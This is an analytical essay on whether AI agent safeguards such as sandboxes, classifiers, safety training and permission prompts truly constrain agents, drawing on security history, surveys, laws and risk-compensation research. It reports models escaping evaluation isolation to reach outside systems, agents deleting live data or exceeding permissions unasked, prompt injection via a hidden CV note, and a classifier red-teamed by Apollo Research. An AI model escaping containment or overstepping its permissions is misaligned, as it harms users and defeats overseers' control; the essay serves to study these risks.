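In October 2026, Anthropic went further and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites. The suspension applies whatever a model is trying to do, but evaluations that need the live web have to wait or use a substitute.

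### Are sandboxes layers?

A sandbox looks like a layer because someone adds it from outside, often without changing the program it contains, and removing it restores all the program's former authority. It also fits the definition of a core constraint, because a sandbox with no network connection blocks both a theft and a harmless download without anyone having to tell them apart.

Whether a sandbox is part of the core or a layer depends on whether the program can get around it, as with the permissions in Anderson's table. If the operating system enforces the sandbox on every action, the program has only the authority that the sandbox leaves it, so the sandbox is part of the core. Otherwise, it is a layer with incomplete coverage. Bhushan contrasts the AISI case with one that OpenAI described in August 2026, in which models under evaluation got past their isolation and reached other organisations'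 systems.

A sandbox can therefore change from a constraint into a layer without anyone modifying it. A flaw in the sandbox may not matter while the agents inside can't find it, but it matters a great deal once they are as good at finding software flaws as Mythos 5. The owner has to reconsider the sandbox with each new model. AISI admits it was too slow to do this with internet access.

### Safety training and filtered data

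Safety training is difficult to classify for the opposite reason. It changes the model's weights, which are clearly part of the core, but it usually leaves the model's knowledge and authority in place. The learned refusal works much like a filter inside the model, and it can miss requests. A model that has learned to refuse requests for ransomware may still write it if it doesn't recognise the request.

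*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) distinguishes controls on what a model is disposed to do from controls on what an agent is able to do. The researchers ran a simulated town in which AI agents could try to steal from, assault or intimidate each other. When fixed rules prohibited these actions, the software blocked all 341 attempted crimes across 18 runs. When the town instead punished crimes afterwards, the typical punished agent committed its next crime within about an hour of simulated time. All the agents used one company's models, and a prompt had encouraged the main offender, so this is weak evidence about agents in general. The researchers also designed the system that enforced the rules. Still, the 341 blocked attempts illustrate that a constraint can stop an action without making the agent less inclined to try it.

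Safety training can reduce how often a model attempts to misbehave, which matters wherever the constraints have gaps. How much it helps depends on how well the training carries over to new situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., Anthropic, May 2026) studied this with older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas nearly eliminated its own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas, even though giving advice is quite different from facing the dilemma. Training on cases that closely resembled the test also improved the score, but not the model's behaviour in separate audits.

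Jack Lindsey was more pessimistic. Writing in December 2026 about the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, he said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect only narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who show that some training can carry over widely, not that most does. Their results also show that one can't tell from a good test score which kind of training a model has had. Someone deciding how much authority to give an agent should therefore treat its safety training as a layer with an unknown miss rate.

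Developers can come closer to constraining the core by removing dangerous material from the text a model learns from. A model that never learned how to make a pathogen more dangerous can't reveal it, however someone asks. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), filtering text related to biological weapons out of the training data of fairly small models. The models kept their other abilities and resisted extensive further training meant to teach them the missing material.

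The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in a prompt, so a search tool could give back much of what the filtering had removed. The filter will also miss some dangerous documents, but it runs before training, when developers have time to check it and no attacker is sending it requests. Filtering works better for specific knowledge than for general skill. For example, a developer could hardly remove a model's ability to find software flaws without making it a worse programmer.

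### Broad tasks and harmful text

Many people want an agent because it can do almost anything. Researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and other organisations proposed several designs that resist prompt injection, but they acknowledge that these designs prevent agents "from solving arbitrary tasks" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*). Hong and colleagues found a similar limit in their review of 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents, none of which had checkable rules that applied across tasks.

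However, a general agent doesn't need all its authority at once. CaMeL makes a new plan for each request, so an assistant with a hundred tools can use only the few in the current plan. This works well when someone can foresee the steps, but badly for a programming agent fixing an unexplained error, because each thing it reads may change what it should do next.

Some tasks also require an agent to act on a stranger's words. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of reading an email and, if it is a meeting request, adding the meeting to a calendar. They consider such tasks the deepest open problem for these defences. A narrow plan can at least limit the harm in the calendar example, because an attacker could use a malicious email to add a false meeting but not to send anyone a tax return. A plan can't limit the harm in this way when the user asks the agent to do whatever a client's email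 says.

Constraints on actions also do little to stop harmful text. Suppose a thief's email leads the accounting firm's assistant to tell the manager that a supplier has new bank details. She logs in to the bank and pays the thief herself. The assistant only wrote a summary, as it is supposed to, and CaMeL's designers explicitly excluded this kind of harm from their goals. The tags could still let the software warn her that the details came from an outside email, but that would be a flag rather than a constraint.

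The danger from Fable is often the text it writes. When someone asks how to make a pathogen more infectious, a list of approved recipients doesn't help, because the answer goes to the person who asked. Anthropic could give everyone Opus 4.8 instead, which would remove Fable's additional dangerous abilities but also the abilities people pay for.

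## Why organisations stop at a layer

A fairly charitable explanation for why organisations stop at a layer is that redesigning the core would remove abilities people pay for and break things they already do with the system. A layer is quick and cheap to add, and easy to remove if it causes trouble. A less charitable explanation is that the layer mainly serves to satisfy regulators, customers and insurers, who can see that a safeguard exists but not how well it works. Organisations held back by cost should go further once redesign becomes cheaper, while those that only want to look safe will stop wherever outsiders stop checking.

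### The price of going further

Claude Code has both a built-in sandbox and a classifier. Anthropic describes the sandbox as "safe but high-maintenance", because the user has to configure it for each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. Running the agent with no checks takes no maintenance. Auto mode takes almost none, because its classifier can judge actions in a project without anyone listing in advance what the project needs.

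The accounting firm faces a similar choice between its email filter and its fixed list of recipients. Suppose leaks would cost the firm $50,000 a year without any safeguard. The filter costs $2,000 a year and prevents 80% of the losses. The list prevents 95%, but costs $20,000 a year in upkeep and lost enquiries. Let L be the loss without safeguards, a the share the filter prevents and r the share the list prevents. If the list works equally well on the leaks that the filter misses, adding it saves

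r × (1 − a) × L = 0.95 × 0.20 × $50,000 = $9,500

a year. On its own, the list would save $47,500 and be well worth its price. Once the filter is in place, the list costs more than it saves, and the firm is right to stop.

That conclusion depends heavily on how well the filter works. The list is worth adding if the filter prevents less than about 58% of the losses, and a firm that never tests its filter can't know whether it does. The calculation also leaves out the clients' losses. If leaks cost clients another $100,000 a year, adding the list would save the firm and its clients a combined $28,500, which is more than the list costs. But the firm would pay the whole cost and get only a third of the benefit, so it can reasonably stop at the filter even when adding the list would be better overall.

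A layer that is easy to remove is less risky to try, but also less likely to last. Theo de Raadt, who founded the OpenBSD operating system, argued in a set of slides that optional security is irrelevant in the long term. He had seen many protections that came with a setting to disable them. When a program stopped working, people used the setting to switch off more than they needed to. Claude Code users who avoid the permission prompts by approving almost any command in advance do much the same thing.

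The slides presented pledge, a feature that OpenBSD's developers introduced in 2015. A developer specifies in a program's code which kinds of operation it will need from then on, such as looking up internet addresses. The operating system stops the program if it tries anything else, and the user has no setting to turn this off.

In *evolution of seccomp*, the Linux developer Kees Cook (2015) objected that pledge is optional too, because OpenBSD still runs programs that don't use it. He assumed de Raadt meant that pledge would stop being optional in practice once developers had built it into everything, which OpenBSD's developers set out to do. In *going full pledge*, Unangst concedes that a few programs probably don't need it. But he argues that a safeguard that works for the first five programs may spread no further if nobody wants to fix the next five, whereas one already used in a hundred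 will probably be extended to the next hundred. Adding pledge to programs also exposed bugs in them.

The work required still limits how far pledge can spread. According to isopenbsdsecu.re, a website that assesses OpenBSD's security features, developers have to carefully split long-running programs into separate parts to use it. OpenBSD's team can do this for software it writes and maintains, but according to the site, the approach is unlikely to scale to large projects developed elsewhere.

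### Safeguards for an audience

An organisation can adopt a safeguard in form while its daily practice stays the same. *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017) calls this symbolic adoption and explains it with the example of a window sticker advertising a burglar alarm. Burglars have told researchers that such stickers put them off, and the paper points out that a sticker can do this whether or not the house has an alarm.

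Sociologists have studied the wider pattern since the 1970s as decoupling, the separation of an organisation's official structure from its actual work. Outsiders often can't judge how well a school or hospital does its job, so they look for signs of good management, such as a safety department or written rules. An organisation without these looks negligent and may face higher insurance premiums or lawsuits. But official rules are general, and following them exactly can interfere with particular jobs. Managers can satisfy outsiders without disrupting the work by keeping the rules on paper and letting staff work around them. Managers then have a reason to avoid close inspection, which would reveal the gap between the rules and the work.

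An organisation can stop at a layer without anyone being dishonest. *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) draws on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational companies. Companies under identical pressure separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Some managers did it deliberately, exploiting how little outsiders could see. In other companies, the gap emerged without a plan as managers tried to respond to conflicting demands.

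An organisation can also follow its policy and get little protection because the policy doesn't work. If a company's developers review every command but approve 86% of the dangerous ones, as Anthropic's testers did, an inspector comparing practice with policy would find no gap, and would have to test the reviewers to discover the problem.

### Security purchases at US hospitals

Angst and colleagues investigated whether symbolic adoption makes security purchases less effective. They combined data on US hospitals from 2005 to 2013 with 938 publicly reported data breaches. The number of hospitals with complete data rose from 3,998 to 5,882, or about 80% of all US hospitals. They measured investment by counting how many of ten security technologies each hospital had, including firewalls, encryption and fingerprint scanners.

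No database records whether a hospital adopted its technology symbolically, so the researchers had to infer it. Their statistical model sorted hospitals into two groups by how the chance of a breach changed over the years. It rose steeply in the first group and stayed fairly flat after 2006 in the second. Hospitals were more likely to be in the first group if they were smaller, older, for-profit, religious or non-teaching, belonged to a smaller health system, or adopted fewer innovative technologies. Apart from the result for teaching hospitals, this matched what the researchers had predicted about symbolic adopters, based partly on the reasoning that hospitals with less money and less public scrutiny have more reason to cut corners. They therefore labelled the first group symbolic and the second substantive.

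By 2013, the model's estimate of the yearly chance of a breach was about 38 percentage points higher for a symbolic adopter than for a substantive one. The chance also rose faster at symbolic adopters with more security technologies, while the number of technologies made no statistically significant difference to the trend at hospitals that were substantive adopters.

The gap between the groups is partly a result of the method, because the model formed the groups from the same breaches it then compared. The symbolic group must also be small, since only about 2% of hospitals had a breach in 2013, and the figure would have been much higher if a large share had a risk near 38%. The study therefore gives no reason to think that most hospitals bought security for show. The results may also be affected by how the researchers counted breaches. They counted a health system's breach against every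 hospital in the system, so a single incident could add dozens to the total.

The study also does not show that the technology protected the substantive adopters. In the published estimates, each additional technology was associated with roughly 43% higher odds of a breach among symbolic adopters by 2013, and roughly 72% higher odds among substantive ones. Firewalls are unlikely to cause breaches. Angst and colleagues suggest that publicity about new security may attract hackers, or that more security may indicate a hospital with more to steal. Hospitals with better tools may also detect more of their breaches.

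The results are therefore decent evidence that the number of safeguards is a poor guide to security, but weak evidence about why hospitals adopted them. An earlier study that Angst and colleagues cite bears more directly on motives. It found that US hospitals were more likely to adopt quality-management programmes in practice, not just on paper, if an accreditation body actively inspected the hospitals and enforced its standards.

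### What companies report about their agents

Many companies are now removing the human review layer without putting a tighter limit in its place. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) describes an October survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. In it, 70% reported that AI in their organisation now acts without human sign-off in cases that would have required it a year earlier. Although 84% said they could see how AI systems access their data and systems, only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

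Illumio published the survey (Lagonsin, 2026, *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*). The company sells software that limits how far an attacker can move through a company's network, so it benefits if readers conclude that agents need limits from outside. By its count, 76% of organisations had a security problem involving AI in the past year or noticed signs of one, so the figure includes some that saw only warning signs.

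Most respondents to Illumio's survey agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than trying to predict every threat. But when asked for their two main controls, only a quarter chose explicitly defining what an agent may do, which came last. Guardrails built into the AI, containment from outside and human oversight came near the top. Some of the other three-quarters may also define an agent's permissions but consider two other controls more important. Still, the results suggest that many people accept the argument for constraining the core but rely on something else.

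Raghu Nandakumara, an Illumio vice president, blames the effort involved. He told Zorz that it is hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do, and that nobody wants to disrupt the workflow that made it useful. Companies plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". His account supports the cost explanation and adds that companies keep putting off further restrictions without ever deciding to stop. In the same survey, 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards.

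Other surveys had similar results, but they were also done for security vendors. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, commissioned *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026) from the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit. Only 8% of respondents said that agents never exceed their intended permissions. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* covers research for another vendor, Cequence, in which chief information or technology officers approved 54.5% of agent deployments and security chiefs only 15.8%. If this is typical, the person who approves a deployment usually has more responsibility for getting new technology working than for preventing its misuse.

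The independent survey by Wu and colleagues covers personal habits rather than company policy, but it allows a rough test of the cost explanation. If developers were weighing costs against risks, they should check more carefully when more is at stake, yet those working on safety-critical systems generally reported checking less closely.

### What three state laws check

The companies that build the most capable models must also satisfy governments. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), the law will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within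 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation.

It is easy to check that a company has published a framework, but much harder to check that its staff follow it. California's law addresses this by letting the state fine a large developer that breaks its own framework. But the developer writes the framework and so decides how much to promise, and outsiders may not learn of a broken promise until something goes wrong.

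Incident reports describe events rather than promises, so they are harder to treat as a formality. But a company can report only what it notices. Equifax would have had nothing to report for most of the 76 days when its monitoring device missed the theft. A regulator that favoured companies with fewer reports could reward the ones with the worst monitoring.

*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor with access to a company's records can check whether staff follow the framework. To find out whether the promised safeguards work, the auditor would also have to measure their miss rates or try to get past them.

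These laws let developers choose between a layer and a core constraint. A company can comply while keeping a permissive model behind classifiers, as long as it describes its safeguards and reports incidents as required. The laws apply to frontier model developers, so they don't require an ordinary business to limit what its agents can do.

Governments can check how people use a safeguard as well as whether it exists. When the United States began paying hospitals to adopt electronic health records, it required "meaningful use", which included using the system for a set percentage of the time. Angst and colleagues think their results support this approach. A similar rule for review steps might require a company to report how many planted dangerous commands its reviewers caught.

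### How partial measures became standard

A first layer might still be a step towards fuller protection. Multi-factor login, web encryption and DMARC were all in partial use for years, and their later progress depended largely on a few powerful organisations.

Google began offering two-step verification to ordinary users in 2011. In 2018, one of its engineers said that fewer than 10% of active Google accounts used it. Google was still encouraging people to enrol when it announced that it would start enrolling them automatically (Fortune, 2021). Google's *Making sign-in safer and more convenient* explains that the best way to keep users safe is to turn on protections by default. By early 2022, the company had automatically enrolled more than 150 million people and required over 2 million YouTube creators to use two-step verification, according to Google's *Making you safer with 2SV*.

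Google also reported a 50% decrease in compromised accounts, which SC Magazine explains is a comparison between automatically enrolled accounts and unenrolled ones. Google began with accounts that already had a suitable backup, such as a phone number, and their owners may have been more careful anyway. Even so, automatic enrolment achieved in months what years of encouragement had not. The voluntary years may have helped, because by the time automatic enrolment began, Google had reduced the second step to a tap on the user's phone. Other organisations still have to turn on a second factor everywhere on their own systems, and Change Healthcare left a portal without one even though company policy required it.

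Websites once used encryption mainly for passwords and payments. Certificates cost money, and installing and renewing them took work. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit service, began issuing free certificates automatically in late 2015. In July 2018, Google's Chrome browser started marking all unencrypted pages as "Not secure". Let's Encrypt reported that about 58% of page loads were encrypted in mid-2017 and 81% in early 2020.

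Cost and appearance both seem to have mattered here. Free certificates removed much of the expense, and the browser warning made unencrypted sites look bad to visitors. Even an owner who cared only about appearances had to encrypt the connection to remove the warning, because the browser checked the connection itself. Concern for appearances can therefore lead to real protection if the visible sign is hard to fake.

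The large mail providers had similar power over DMARC but used less of it. Since 2024, Google and Yahoo have required bulk senders to publish a DMARC policy, but they accept a policy of "none". The US Department of Homeland Security had demanded more in October 2017, when it gave federal civilian agencies 90 days to publish at least a "none" policy and a year to change it to "reject". Most of the agencies' domains met the final deadline.

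The agencies also had old systems and outside services that sent mail in their name, so the difficulty of enforcement can't fully explain why other organisations stay at "none". Most agencies made the change once they had a deadline and someone checked that they enforced their policy, not just that they had one. But a mail provider can't order its customers to change as easily as a government can order its own agencies, and a provider that blocked every sender without enforcement would lose a lot of legitimate mail.

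Many partial measures never reach this stage. Java's developers eventually disabled the Security Manager, and most Content Security Policies that restrict scripts still contain the setting that can undo their main protection. Google could impose two-step verification because it controlled the accounts, and browser makers could pressure websites because visitors reached them through a browser. In both cases, software could also check whether the protection was in place.

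Companies that make AI agents have similar control over defaults. When Anthropic made auto mode the default in August 2026, it gave a filter to many people who would never have set one up. A strict sandbox is harder to turn on for everyone, because Anthropic doesn't know which parts of the network each project needs. An email assistant is easier to restrict by default. Its maker could limit it to people the accounting firm has already written to, enforce this on the mail server, and let the firm add other addresses. The firm would then have the fixed list of recipients from the first day, and removing it would take effort.

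## When a partial safeguard raises total risk

A firm that has only the filter may come to rely on it and give the assistant more to do. Suppose the assistant sends 500 emails a month, one in 1,000 of them is dangerous, and each dangerous email that gets out costs $2,000 on average. Without a filter, the expected loss is $1,000 a month. A filter that stops 80% of dangerous emails cuts it to $200. The office manager then lets the assistant handle tax returns too, so it sends 1,500 emails a month, and each dangerous one that gets out costs $10,000 on average. Even with the filter, the expected loss is now $3,000 a month, three times what it was before the firm had one.

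The general argument has four premises:

1. A layer lowers the chance that any one use of a system causes harm.
2. People then believe the system is safer than it really is.
3. They therefore use it more, or for riskier things.
4. The harm from this extra use exceeds the harm that the layer prevents.

If all four are true, total harm rises even though the safeguard works. Harm can also rise without any false belief. A manager who knows how often the filter fails may decide that the extra work is worth the extra risk. That may be a good decision if the firm bears the losses itself. A false belief is worse because it leads people to take risks they would refuse if they knew the facts.

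### The break-even point

Expected harm is the product of four quantities:

harm = uses × share dangerous × miss rate × average harm

A safety layer lowers the miss rate. The product of the other three factors is the exposure, the harm that would occur if nothing were stopped. In the example, the filter cut the miss rate to a fifth of what it had been, but the exposure grew fifteenfold because the assistant sent three times as many emails and each leak did five times as much harm.

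Harm returns to its old level when exposure has grown by a factor equal to the old miss rate divided by the new one. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, people missed 910 dangerous commands and auto mode's classifier missed 116 of the same commands. A company that replaces this kind of human review with the classifier could therefore have nearly eight times as much exposure (910 ÷ 116) before harm returned to its old level. Exposure is the number of actions agents take, multiplied by the share that are dangerous and by the average harm, so if all three double, exposure grows eightfold and cancels the gain.

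The margin depends heavily on what the classifier replaces. The next table uses its 11% miss rate from the experiment.

| Check before the switch | Miss rate | Exposure at which harm returns to its old level |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 9.1 times the old |
| The testers | 86% | 7.8 times |
| A reviewer who misses half (assumed) | 50% | 4.5 times |
| A careful reviewer (assumed) | 5% | 0.45 times |

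For the careful reviewer, the switch immediately more than doubles harm, even if nobody uses the agent more than before. The premise that the layer lowers the chance of harm is false here because the new layer replaces a better one.

A company can't estimate its break-even point from the average tester's miss rate, because its most careful people may handle its most dangerous work. If reviewers who miss 5% handle 90% of the exposure, and people like the testers handle the rest, together they miss about 13%. A rise in exposure of only about a fifth would then cancel the gain from the classifier.

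Improving the classifier raises the break-even point. After Apollo Research, a British AI safety startup, attacked the classifier with synthetic cases, Anthropic gave it more information about the environment it was protecting, which was the main change. Its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%, so exposure to attacks of this kind could be about 1.7 times as high without more of them getting through.

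### Headlines without warnings

People can become overconfident when they misread the absence of a warning. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) studied this in *The Implied Truth Effect*, using the warnings that Facebook began attaching to false news stories after the 2016 US election. Fact-checkers can examine only a small share of what people post, so a headline without a warning may have passed a check or never been checked.

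It is rational to trust an unmarked headline somewhat more when others carry warnings. Let p be the chance that a headline is true before the reader looks for a warning, and let c be the share of false headlines that the checkers catch. If they never mark a true headline by mistake, then

P(true | no warning) = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − c))

With p at 50% and c at 20%, the chance that an unmarked headline is true rises only to about 56%. But a reader who thinks the checkers catch 90% of false headlines will estimate it at about 91%. The manager could make the same mistake with the firm's email filter. If she thinks it misses 2% of dangerous emails and it really misses 20%, she underestimates the remaining danger by a factor of ten.

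In an experiment with 5,271 Americans, warnings on half of the false headlines slightly reduced belief in the marked ones and very slightly increased belief in the others. On a scale from 0 to 1, participants gave false headlines an average accuracy rating of 0.220 when none had warnings. When half had warnings, the average was 0.187 for the marked false headlines and 0.229 for the unmarked ones.

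The effects were larger in a second experiment, with 1,568 social media users. Without any warnings, users said they would consider sharing 29.8% of false headlines. When three-quarters of the false headlines were stamped "FALSE" in red, the figure fell to 16.1% for those headlines but rose to 36.2% for the unmarked false ones. The average across all false headlines was about 21%, so the warnings clearly helped overall.

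If the effects on marked and unmarked headlines stayed the same at lower coverage, warnings would increase the sharing of false headlines if fewer than about 32% of those headlines carried one. The effect on unmarked headlines might well shrink as coverage fell, but only if people knew how low the coverage was. Participants in the second experiment knew that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines, so it was reasonable for them to trust the unmarked ones somewhat more.

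Pennycook and colleagues also found that the extra willingness to share unmarked headlines disappeared when they stamped "TRUE" on most of the true headlines. People could then tell that an unstamped headline was unchecked. An AI agent could similarly show which of its actions a classifier had approved and which the classifier had never checked.

A label can also mislead people about a danger it isn't meant to cover. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) showed news posts to 1,354 people in the United States and Europe, with or without labels on AI-generated images. The labels made people a little better at rejecting false claims illustrated with AI images. But people who saw labels on some posts were more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images, even though the labels indicate only how an image was made. They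 also believed fewer true claims with AI images. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones than people who saw no labels, though the difference was barely statistically significant.

### Guardrails and trust in AI

The evidence on trust in AI itself is more mixed. In the experiment closest to the argument, *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked with agents that an attacker had secretly turned against them. A recruitment assistant, for example, ranked candidates according to a hidden note in one of the CVs. Some participants saw one general warning at the start, others saw a reminder beside every answer, and others got an alert that interrupted them when the output was suspicious.

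About 8.6% of the people with the single warning noticed anything odd, compared with 20% of those with reminders and 25% of those with alerts. But among the people who noticed nothing, those with reminders or alerts often ended up trusting the agent more. One participant said that the alerts "improved my overall sense of safety". Before the tasks, about three-quarters of people were confident that they could spot problems with AI, but they noticed attacks no more often than the others.

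Even with alerts, 75% of people noticed nothing, compared with 91.4% of those with the single warning. By the break-even formula, a company that replaced the warning with alerts would lose the whole benefit if its employees then gave the agent 22% more exposure. This optimistically assumes that everyone who notices something odd also prevents the harm.

The experiment is weak evidence about trust. Every group received some warning, so it can't show whether having warnings raises trust. The paper also gives different group sizes in its text and its tables. The people who noticed nothing despite an alert may have been unusually trusting to begin with.

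Official assurances may have little effect on trust. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people in Germany to imagine investing an inheritance of €100,000 through an online adviser. Some learned that an inspection agency had certified the AI, and others that mathematicians had proved it would respect their preferences. Neither group trusted the AI more than people who received no assurance did, though those told of the proof felt they understood it better.

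The average investment was about €51,700 with no assurance, €54,500 with the certificate and €56,000 with the proof, but differences of this size could easily be due to chance. The experiment may underestimate the effect of real assurances, because it told participants what each kind did not guarantee, which advertisements rarely do. Participants also had none of their own money at stake.

Some safeguards make people more careful. In *Safety Nudges* (2026), participants tried a software extension that flagged risks in a chatbot's answers. Afterwards they scrutinised individual answers more, but their general trust in chatbots hardly changed. Thirteen of them described the extension with words like reminder, reassurance or safety net, and someone who sees it as a safety net might check unflagged answers less carefully. The study compared participants' own reports from before and after they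 got the extension, so some of the change may have another cause.

Users can also see a protective feature as a danger. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) reports that people felt less protected when a chatbot let them chat without logging in. Some found this more private, but others saw an account as a safe place for their information. About one in six participants believed no privacy control could really protect them.

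Changing what people think of a system doesn't always change what they do with it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on an AI that tended to flatter its users. Among 2,610 people, the stronger labels slightly lowered trust in the AI but had little effect on how far its advice swayed them. A safeguard might similarly raise trust without leading anyone to take more risks, so the claim that people will take more risks needs separate evidence.

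### Seat belts and reckless driving

The best-known evidence comes from cars. In 1966 the US government began requiring seat belts and other safety devices in vehicles. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers responded by driving more recklessly, a response now called risk compensation or the Peltzman effect. By his estimate, the rules caused more accidents but made each one less harmful, so about as many drivers died as before. In Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he calls the study "a primitive piece of work" but defends its theory, and says the remaining debate is about the size of the effect in particular cases.

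Estimates of how much drivers offset safety devices by taking more risks vary a lot. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving, but far too little to cancel the devices' benefit. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's own model with better data and found little or no offsetting effect. But Chirinko and Harper (1993), in *Buckle up or slow down?*, concluded that the effect was substantial, though hard to measure precisely. According to *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data*, most studies have found some compensation, but they used population totals, which are weak evidence of how individual drivers behave.

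If wearing seat belts leads drivers to take more risks, deaths among pedestrians and cyclists should rise, since belts don't protect them. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, found no significant evidence of this in US data, although belts saved fewer lives than the government had estimated.

Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022) extended the data to 2019 in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* and found that laws allowing police to stop drivers just for not wearing a belt reduced deaths inside vehicles by 5 to 9%. Deaths outside vehicles did not rise in their main analyses, but did in several analyses that gave more weight to populous states, where a state had tightened an existing law. Some compensation therefore remains possible.

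A safeguard raises total harm only if people take enough extra risk to cancel more than its entire benefit. Even Peltzman's original estimate was that drivers cancelled roughly all of the benefit, and most later estimates are well below that. The evidence from cars therefore supports the claim that people sometimes take more risks when they feel protected, but gives little support to the claim that this outweighs the benefit.

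AI agents may be different because their use can grow much faster. A driver who feels safe might drive a little faster or more often but can't spend eight times as many hours on the road, whereas a company that trusts its agents can start a hundred of them in an afternoon. Anthropic describes how Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, runs research agents in auto mode overnight and has staff review the finished code in the morning. This would be impractical if someone had to approve each command.

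Auto mode also seems to meet the conditions for risk compensation. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) summarises a review by Hedlund (2000), which found that people compensate only in some situations, depending on whether they can see the safeguard, how well they think it works, whether they have a motive to change their behaviour, and how much control they have over the situation. Developers notice when the permission prompts disappear. They may have read that the classifier beat human reviewers, they want to finish more work, and they decide which tasks to give the agent. By contrast, a novelist who never triggers Fable's classifiers has little reason to behave differently.

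This is only a prediction, because research on risk compensation has dealt almost entirely with injuries and health. The survey by Wu and colleagues gives a hint about software. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy were no more likely to use other safeguards. If they were trying to keep their total risk constant, they would have been more likely to use them. But the survey didn't follow anyone over time, so it can't show whether a safeguard made people give their agents more autonomy.

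### A second seal on the space shuttle

Sagan calls the same problem "overcompensation" when it occurs in organisations that add backups. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger on January 28, 1986 may be an example. Each joint in its booster rockets had two rubber rings, one behind the other, to hold in the hot gas. The night before the launch, engineers at the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, warned that cold weather could stop the rings from sealing. Their managers overruled them, and the company recommended the launch in writing, stating that if the first ring failed to seat, the second would.

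The cold affected both rings, gas escaped, and all seven astronauts died. NASA had stopped classifying the second ring as a dependable backup in 1982, but people still used it as a reason to launch. They also had other reasons, since the launch had already slipped several times and earlier shuttles had survived damage to their rings. If the joint had only had one ring, the managers might have waited for a warmer day or launched anyway.

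### Chalk for a climber who will fall

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, make a more radical argument, which doesn't require anyone to hold a false belief. They imagine a climber who is certain to fall and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so it is kinder to refuse and let her fall from four feet. Similarly, if an AI system is bound to fail eventually, safety measures that only postpone the failure until the system is more powerful make that failure worse.

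Suppose a system has a 50% chance of failing each year, and the damage from a failure grows by 20% a year. If a failure in the first year would do one unit of damage, the expected damage from the first failure is 1.25 units. A safeguard that halves the yearly chance of failure to 25% doubles the expected damage to 2.5 units, because the first failure tends to come later, when it does more damage.

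However, the calculation counts only the first failure. This makes sense if that failure ends development, either by destroying everything or by frightening people into stopping. If developers would repair the damage and carry on, the safeguard halves the expected damage in every year. Even an early failure might do serious harm, since Cappelen and colleagues define a failure as an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people.

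Optimists say that safety can improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues doubt it, because safeguards rely on fallible people and equipment, and because preventing every disaster takes much more precision than causing one. Others want to limit the damage from a failure. A core constraint can do this by giving an agent less authority, but a filter doesn't reduce the damage possible when it misses something.

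Cappelen and colleagues present their argument as a puzzle and accept that it doesn't apply to most ordinary safety measures. Locking a front door doesn't make burglars more powerful. The accounting firm's filter doesn't make the assistant more powerful either, unless the firm gives the assistant more authority because of the filter.

### Auto mode in real sessions

Anthropic has published some evidence on the net result for its own product, based on sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It used only accounts that had agreed to share their data, and a model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The agent did something seriously harmful that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting data from a live database, in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The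 gap appeared at every level of severity.

The company also reports that, among business customers who adopted auto mode, users shipped about 25% more code changes. If exposure grew by the same 25%, total harm in auto mode would be

1.25 × 2.4 ÷ 6.3 ≈ 48%

of its level under manual approval. Exposure would have to grow about 2.6 times to cancel the gain. On these figures, the extra use falls well short of making things worse.

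But this calculation depends on several doubtful assumptions. The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say how often it flags sessions in each mode. If its systems flag many harmless auto mode sessions, the serious share will be low even if serious harm is just as common. The number of code changes is also a poor measure of exposure. An agent that runs all night may take many more actions per change, and the 25% doesn't measure whether people now give agents riskier work.

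Users also chose their own mode. The company advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and mistakes on those systems are what count as serious harm. Manual approval may therefore look worse partly because people use it for more dangerous work. But some auto mode users previously had no checks at all. According to Anthropic, Gusto adopted auto mode because its engineers were so tired of prompts that they were switching them off. With prompts off, these engineers had a miss rate of 100% and were already letting the agent run freely, so they had less room to increase their exposure when they adopted the classifier.

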